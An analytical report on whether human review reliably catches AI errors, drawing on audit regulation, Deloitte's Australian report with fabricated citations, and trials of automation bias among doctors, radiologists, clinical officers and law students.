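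Teams can document less about a tool if they check all its output against the sources it cites, because a source such as meeting minutes is better evidence than any summary of it. Variation in the tool's answers causes the most trouble when nobody checks the source and the answer itself is used as evidence.

The web version of the FRC's guidance has a notice saying that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human has verified the result. That seems fine because readers can open the official PDF, but readers of an audit report have no verified original to check.

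### Whether the tools improve audits

Alongside the guidance, the FRC reviewed how the six largest British firms approve software for audits. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that the firms counted how many teams used some of the more popular tools, typically to manage licences, and one had usage targets. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. A usage target without a quality measure encourages staff to use a tool whether or not it works. The firms supplied this information in 2024, so they may have improved since.

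Measuring quality is harder than testing a bank's lending model, because an auditor may never hear about a fraud she missed. A firm could run a tool on old audits in which fraud later came to light, or plant false entries in a copy of a client's ledger. The firm would learn more from either test than from counting the tool's users.

The FRC followed up in March 2026 with guidance on generative AI and agents. The human auditor remains accountable. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) calls the guidance the first from any audit regulator. If that is right, the American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, had issued nothing comparable by then.

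The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is fairly permissive. A firm may accept a higher risk of AI errors if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find serious misstatements. In one example, a tool scores contracts for risk and picks which ones the auditor will examine, and nobody reviews the individual scores. Auditors mostly use professional judgement to decide how much checking is enough. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the FRC developed the guidance with a working group that includes eight audit firms, which may help explain why it gives firms so much freedom.

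According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), inspectors had seen only limited use of generative AI on audits by July, although some firms were starting to use it for audit procedures and documentation. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor it.

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes their ethics code. Journal of Accountancy's *Accounting ethics in the age of AI* explains that the code's duties of competence, care and confidentiality apply to AI, and that accountants can't delegate their judgement to it. Auditors must also stay independent of their clients. A firm that builds an AI system to process a client's invoices could later be auditing its own system's work.

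### Testing every transaction

The best argument for AI in auditing is that it can examine every transaction. Suppose a company records 100,000 sales and 100 are fake. If an auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%. Auditors improve on this by focusing on large or odd entries, but they still leave most of the ledger unread, whereas software can score all 100,000 sales.

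If the software flags 80 of the 100 fakes and 2% of the genuine sales, the auditor has to check about 2,080 sales, of which only one in 26 is fake. At ten minutes each, this would take her nearly 350 hours. The firm can shorten the list by raising the threshold for flagging a sale, but the software will then miss more fakes. The firm should record why it chose the threshold, because it determines which sales nobody checks.

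Scoring a sale also gives weaker evidence than examining it. The auditor can check a sale in her sample against the delivery note and the customer's payment. The software may have only the ledger, where a careful fraudster's entries look normal. The FRC accepts that a tool covering every item may give less conclusive evidence about each one, and it warns firms not to overstate what the tool proves.

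The FRC's 2025 guidance gives a good example of the judgement involved. A tool flags some of a retailer's ledger entries because their values are unusual for their descriptions. The audit team finds the values are correct. It could stop there, but it realises that the entries the tool did *not* flag might be the odd ones. It examines those too and finds that the transactions are genuine but have the wrong descriptions. The team then documents why it is satisfied that there was no fraud and that no other entries have wrong descriptions.

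An auditor who only cleared the flagged entries would have missed this. An inspector who saw only the tool's list, with a tick beside each entry, could not tell whether the auditor had checked anything else.

### Review in daily work

The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) studied generative AI at one medium-sized accounting practice and followed four people there for six months. *AI in accountancy How to mitigate the risks* (Herman, 2026) lists the four uses the researchers examined: corporate finance research, benchmarking for internal audits, reviewing board minutes to plan an audit, and extracting information from Companies House, the official register of British companies.

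These uses need different amounts of checking. An accountant can compare a figure from Companies House with the original filing in seconds. Checking a summary of board minutes takes much longer, because she has to look for what the AI left out. ICAS recommends always checking summaries against the original sources and watching for AI that filters what the accountant sees.

The FRC's example about board minutes goes further and has the auditor read the minutes herself. She then saves much less time, but the summary may still draw her attention to something she would have missed. Like an engineer who makes her own estimate first, she should probably read the minutes before the summary. Otherwise she may look only for the problems the summary mentions, which the Journal of Accountancy calls anchoring bias.

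ICAS also worries that AI will weaken the training of junior staff. That would eventually weaken review too, because someone who has never worked through a set of minutes on their own will struggle to notice what a summary omits. Four people in one practice are too few to show how common these problems are, but they illustrate that "review" can mean a ten-second comparison or an afternoon of reading.

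### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The big audit firms also sell consulting, which ISA 230 does not cover. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to check whether the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers on welfare was working properly. The department allowed Deloitte to use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code.

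Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations before delivering the report, according to a letter from Deloitte that the Department of Finance released. Formatting a citation is fairly safe, but a language model asked to complete one may invent plausible details.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the footnotes three days before the final report was due. Emails it released include its list of a dozen formatting problems, mostly broken links. Nothing on the list was about whether the cited works existed.

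Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, spotted the errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the report's date, a journalist asked the department about several sources. The report attributed two books to the academic Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed.

Deloitte replied the same day that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources" and that the errors did not affect the substance. Its corrections make this hard to accept. Deloitte replaced six citations to various pages of a nonexistent book with citations to a single chapter of a different book. It apparently kept the claims and then looked for a real source to support them.

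Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation from a federal judge. The report attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The errors therefore extended beyond the footnotes, contrary to Deloitte's assurance to the department.

On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that AI had caused the errors and that it had told its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the cause. But in a letter the client department released, a senior official wrote that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was to blame. She noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

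The corrected report came out in October. According to Deloitte's covering letter, it now disclosed the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved from the start. The letter does not mention disclosing the AI that had produced the false citations.

Deloitte also gave two accounts of its checking. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output but missed some errors. In October its chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if somebody only glanced at the citations, but Deloitte did not explain in either letter who had checked them or how.

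HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte checked the corrected version by hand, without AI. But the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The refund was small for a firm of Deloitte's size, and the threat to its future contracts probably mattered more. By December the government was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The partner responsible was reportedly retiring from the firm (Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm*, 2025).

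Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada, where a million-dollar report for a provincial government reportedly contained fabricated research. Fortune (2025) found no public information about a refund as of late November. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but the second makes it harder to blame the problem on one careless team in Australia.

### Which rule would have caught the errors

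If Deloitte had told the department that AI had completed the citations, the official who tested the links might have searched for the books too. But Deloitte already had a disclosure policy, and the team ignored it. A ban on using AI for citations would have prevented these errors if the team had obeyed it, but it would not prevent ordinary human mistakes.

A file that met the auditors' standard would have been more reliable. If Deloitte had required its staff to save the relevant page of every source before citing it, they could not have met that requirement for a book that does not exist. The report had at least 141 footnotes, so at five minutes each, saving the pages would have taken about twelve hours, which is affordable on a contract of this size. It would also have caught mistakes that may have had nothing to do with AI. For example, when the department later checked the references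 line by line, it found a real article cited with its two authors' first names swapped.

The saved pages would not guarantee that the sources support the argument. The journalist also pointed out that the report cited an article by Terry Carney, under a false title, to support a recommendation that the article seemed to argue against. Deloitte called this conflict largely academic. A reviewer with the article on file could have read it and judged the conflict before the department published the report.

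An opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every citation in a court filing, but nobody has the same reason to check a consultant's report. The department was lucky that Rudge read this one closely. Clients could choose ten citations at random and ask for the saved pages. If a tenth of the citations were false, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and a single invented book would justify checking the rest.

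The Australian government plans to put some of this into its contracts. Oberon Review reports that new clauses will make consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, and require them to be open about using it. The law firm Mallesons describes a separate model clause that requires suppliers to provide records, but only while they are using AI to deliver the service. Mallesons suggests that agencies consider extending this duty, and they should, because Deloitte's team had stopped using the AI weeks before anyone asked about the books.

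## Experiments on whether human review catches AI errors

According to Deloitte's first account, its staff reviewed the AI's citations but missed the invented books. Nearly every rule on professional AI use is based on the assumption that a careful reviewer would usually catch such errors. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice and by measuring the results when doctors and law students work with AI.

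### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the real recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

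Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The doctors had over twelve minutes per case, while Cigna's doctors reportedly took 1.2 seconds per claim, so extreme haste can't explain the drop. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

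But the trial had no group that worked without AI. The doctors with altered advice were misled and also did not get three correct recommendations, so the 14 points combine both effects. ChatGPT was also wrong in half of their cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

An earlier experiment suggests that wrong advice makes radiologists less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The inexperienced group would very likely have got more than a fifth right with no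 suggestion.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording doctors' answers before they saw the AI's. In their study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then read the AI's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

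In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so a doctor who was already half persuaded may have judged them generously. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that citations will make AI output easy to check. A reviewer who finds a relevant source may stop there, as someone at Deloitte might have done with the article that seemed to contradict the report's recommendation.

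Simple warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted these errors by hand, whereas the rating models might make the same mistake as ChatGPT when an error is real, and so fail to flag it.

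### Whether doctors lose skill

Reviewers also need to maintain their own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Afterwards, the clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

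Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Perhaps the doctors had come to expect the software to point things out. But a lot else changed in these clinics at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those effects from the effect of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but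 they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think AI may have partly made up for a decline it had caused. A change in the patients or the workload would explain both figures just as well.

A comparison group would help to settle this. If the rate at similar clinics that had not yet adopted AI fell from 28% to 24% over the same months, AI could account for only about two of the six points. It would be better still to choose at random which clinics get the software first. Other evidence is more reassuring. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Even if AI caused the Polish decline, the doctors probably paid less attention rather than forgetting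 within three months what an adenoma looks like, since they had an average of 27 years' experience. Reduced attention might be easier to reverse.

### Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

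Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. They counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed many of these cancers, so counting them is a much better test than checking whether doctors agree with the software.

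In a trial of AI-supported mammography, the rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it did. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

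In MASAI, radiologists using AI did at least about as well as two radiologists without it. The trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Some may well have read a scan less carefully when the software gave it a low score, but that comparison includes any cancers they missed because of this. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs to know how well the reviewers and the AI perform together more than how biased each reviewer is.

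The arrangement also makes good use of radiologists' time. A radiologist still read every scan, and the second reading went to the women most likely to need it. Requiring two people to read every scan would have taken more time and probably found fewer cancers.

### Clinics in Nairobi where AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by having AI check clinicians' work. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As the officer types, a program called AI Consult checks the record in the background. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the officer may ignore, and red for a serious concern that the officer must read before continuing.

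*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinical officers with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. The researchers work for Penda, the local health authority and OpenAI, whose model runs the program. Because the doctors judged written records, which AI Consult prompts officers to complete, part of the improvement may be better record-keeping.

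*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then tested whether AI support improved patients' outcomes. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert graders judged that the officers with AI wrote better notes and chose more appropriate treatments. It is unclear whether this helped patients, partly because treatment rarely failed in either group.

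The trial also found that people can trust AI too little. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought 71.6% of the officers' responses were unjustified. iAfrica reports that two patients died in the earlier study, and that officers might have prevented their deaths by following the alerts.

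More alerts would not necessarily have helped. When Penda tested the program, it raised so many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories that the company had to make it more lenient. Officers who get a red alert for every patient soon stop reading them. Officers also learned from the alerts they did read, since the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study.

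### Law students and legal research tools

Legal experiments have mostly tested whether AI improves the work, not whether people catch its errors. The first randomised trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but their work only slightly better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found stronger results with OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal research program. LawNext (2025) reports that 127 students completed six assignments each and that both programs improved quality in four of the six.

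The students handed in work containing 11 fabrications when they used o1-preview and 3 when they used Vincent AI. They would have used each program for about 250 assignments, so at most about one in 23 of the o1-preview assignments contained a fabrication. These totals leave out any fabrications that the students noticed and removed, so they don't measure how well the students checked.

Another trial, in which about 100 law students wrote memos for an imaginary client, comes closer to testing review. Some used AI from the start. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to summarise the sources also did better on the next task, even without AI, which is some evidence against a quick loss of skill. All the students then had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Weak drafts often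 improved, but some of the best got worse because students accepted changes that damaged their own good analysis.

AI may be easier to supervise when it directs the reader to the source text. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time the students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while the summaries made no difference.

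Legal research tools still make many errors for lawyers to catch. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that leading tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in the tests in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools from the two main legal databases on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

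The answer key was a survey of the same laws that had taken government lawyers more than six months, and it also contained mistakes. The researchers' own program initially scored 83% for accuracy. When they checked its apparent errors against the statutes, many turned out to be real provisions that the lawyers had missed, and the score rose to 92%. A supervisor who relied on the lawyers' survey to check the program would have changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

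OpenAI's tests indicate that the best general models now invent far fewer cases, but choosing the wrong real case is a separate problem. Demir gave ten models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. For 1,670 passages, the correct answer was "none of these". On these, six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time. These were mostly cheap models, so the most capable ones may do better. The best model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a second, specialised model agreed, but this left more passages for a person to check.

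AI citation checkers can do some of the checking, but they raise many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55%. This implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A lawyer who gets that many false alarms may start ignoring them, as the clinical officers in Nairobi did.

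### When errors become rare

Suppose an AI system makes errors in 2% of its outputs and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors. In 1,000 outputs there are 20 errors, of which she catches 12 and misses 8.

Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors and a reviewer catches 60% of them, so 8 get through. If a better system makes only 10 errors and she still catches 60%, 4 get through. But because she now finds fewer mistakes, she may start to skim. If her catch rate falls to 20%, 8 errors get through again, and clients are no better off than before.

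| AI error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share caught | Errors that get through | Outputs read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 60% | 8 | 83 |
| 1% | 10 | 60% | 4 | 167 |
| 1% | 10 | 20% | 8 | 500 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 2,500 |

In the last row, the system makes so few errors that clients are much safer even with a bored reviewer. But at ten minutes per output, she spends more than 400 hours reviewing for each error she catches, so a firm might reasonably ask whether her time would be better spent on other work.

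The catch rates in this example are invented. The trials in which doctors received wrong advice used error rates of 30% to 50%, so they don't measure how far attention falls when only one output in 500 is wrong. Their results also may not carry over from doctors to an engineer checking a beam or a broker reading an agent's email. The direction of the effect is still plausible. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research on pilots, doctors and soldiers that found people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

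More time should therefore help, but a minimum reading time won't be enough, because the Pakistani doctors made mistakes even with twelve minutes per case. Ease of checking also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably prevent this.

Another safeguard is to have the reviewer write down her own answer before seeing the AI's. Doctors in the dermatology study did this and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers when the AI was wrong, so it is only a partial solution. Its main benefit may be exposing disagreements, which a firm could send to a second person. It would also have made the agreement rates in Utah's prescribing trial more informative.

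Firms can measure reviewers' attention directly by planting errors. If a firm adds 20 false outputs to every 1,000, a reviewer sees an error roughly every 50 outputs even when the AI almost never makes one. If she catches 12 of the 20, her true catch rate is probably between about 40% and 80%. Repeating the test for a year would give the firm a much better estimate. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, and someone must remove the ones she misses before they reach a client.

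Professionals can't easily test this for themselves. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that legal rules and ethics opinions call for lawyers to assess how reliable AI tools are, but that the methods for doing so don't exist. A solicitor in a small firm can't run a trial, but she could at least ask the supplier how often the tool makes errors on work like hers and how many of those errors human reviewers caught.

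### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

A reviewer who notices an AI error must also be willing to overrule it. The prospect of a lawsuit may discourage her.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the description did not mention AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

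On these figures, a radiologist who makes a mistake is much better off if the AI made it too. If the software flags a scan that looks normal to her, her safe choice is to agree and order more tests. Suppose it flags 100 scans and 20 of the patients have a bleed. A confident radiologist might correctly dismiss 60 of the 80 false alarms. One who worries about being sued accepts all 100, so 60 more patients get tests they don't need. Her review changes none of the software's decisions, but the hospital can still say that a doctor reviewed every scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on the research, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients bear the burden of anxiety and follow-up tests.

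Record-keeping rules could make this worse. A log of the AI's warning and the doctor's decision to overrule it helps an auditor, but a patient's lawyer would also want to show it to a jury.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same research team tested a remedy. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who wrongly overruled the AI. 74.7% sided with the patient when she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when she had also read it beforehand without AI. Recording a first opinion may therefore protect the doctor from liability as well as preserve her independent judgement, although it takes longer. In the first study, telling jurors about the AI's error rates also made them more lenient.

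Unlike a real jury, the participants read a short description, heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, and did not debate the verdict. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. But doctors can become cautious about disagreeing with a machine without knowing exactly what a jury would do.

### Whether a reviewer can make things worse

If AI is better than the person who checks it, the check may do more harm than good. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches 12. If she also changes 2% of the 980 correct outputs into wrong ones, she adds about 20 new errors, so about 28 reach clients instead of 20. Her review reduces errors only if she spoils fewer than 1.2% of the correct outputs. If the system makes only 2 errors in 1,000 and she catches 20% of them, she has to spoil fewer than one in about 2,500.

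*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors, half of whom had access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the rest. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved doctors' work, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so their lead over unaided doctors has presumably grown.

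Wanting somebody to be accountable is a good reason to name a responsible person, but it doesn't require that person to approve every output, especially if their approval makes the outputs worse.

A better reply is that these trials gave the AI and the doctors the same tidy written case. In practice, a doctor can see that a patient is short of breath, and a solicitor may know that her client is behind on the rent. A reviewer who has information the AI lacks can improve its work even if she reasons less well from the facts they share. The arithmetic also counts all errors equally, although preventing one fatal overdose is worth many clumsy changes to harmless notes.

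This reply is convincing for most professional work today, because so much of that work depends on facts that nobody has written down. It is weaker for closed tasks, such as rating a scan or checking a claim against a list of covered conditions, where the reviewer sees the same material as the software. If a trial on the scale of MASAI found that AI alone outperformed AI with a reviewer on such a task, requiring a person to approve each result would harm the people the rule is meant to protect. Reviewers could then check the cases that are difficult for the AI and random samples of the rest.
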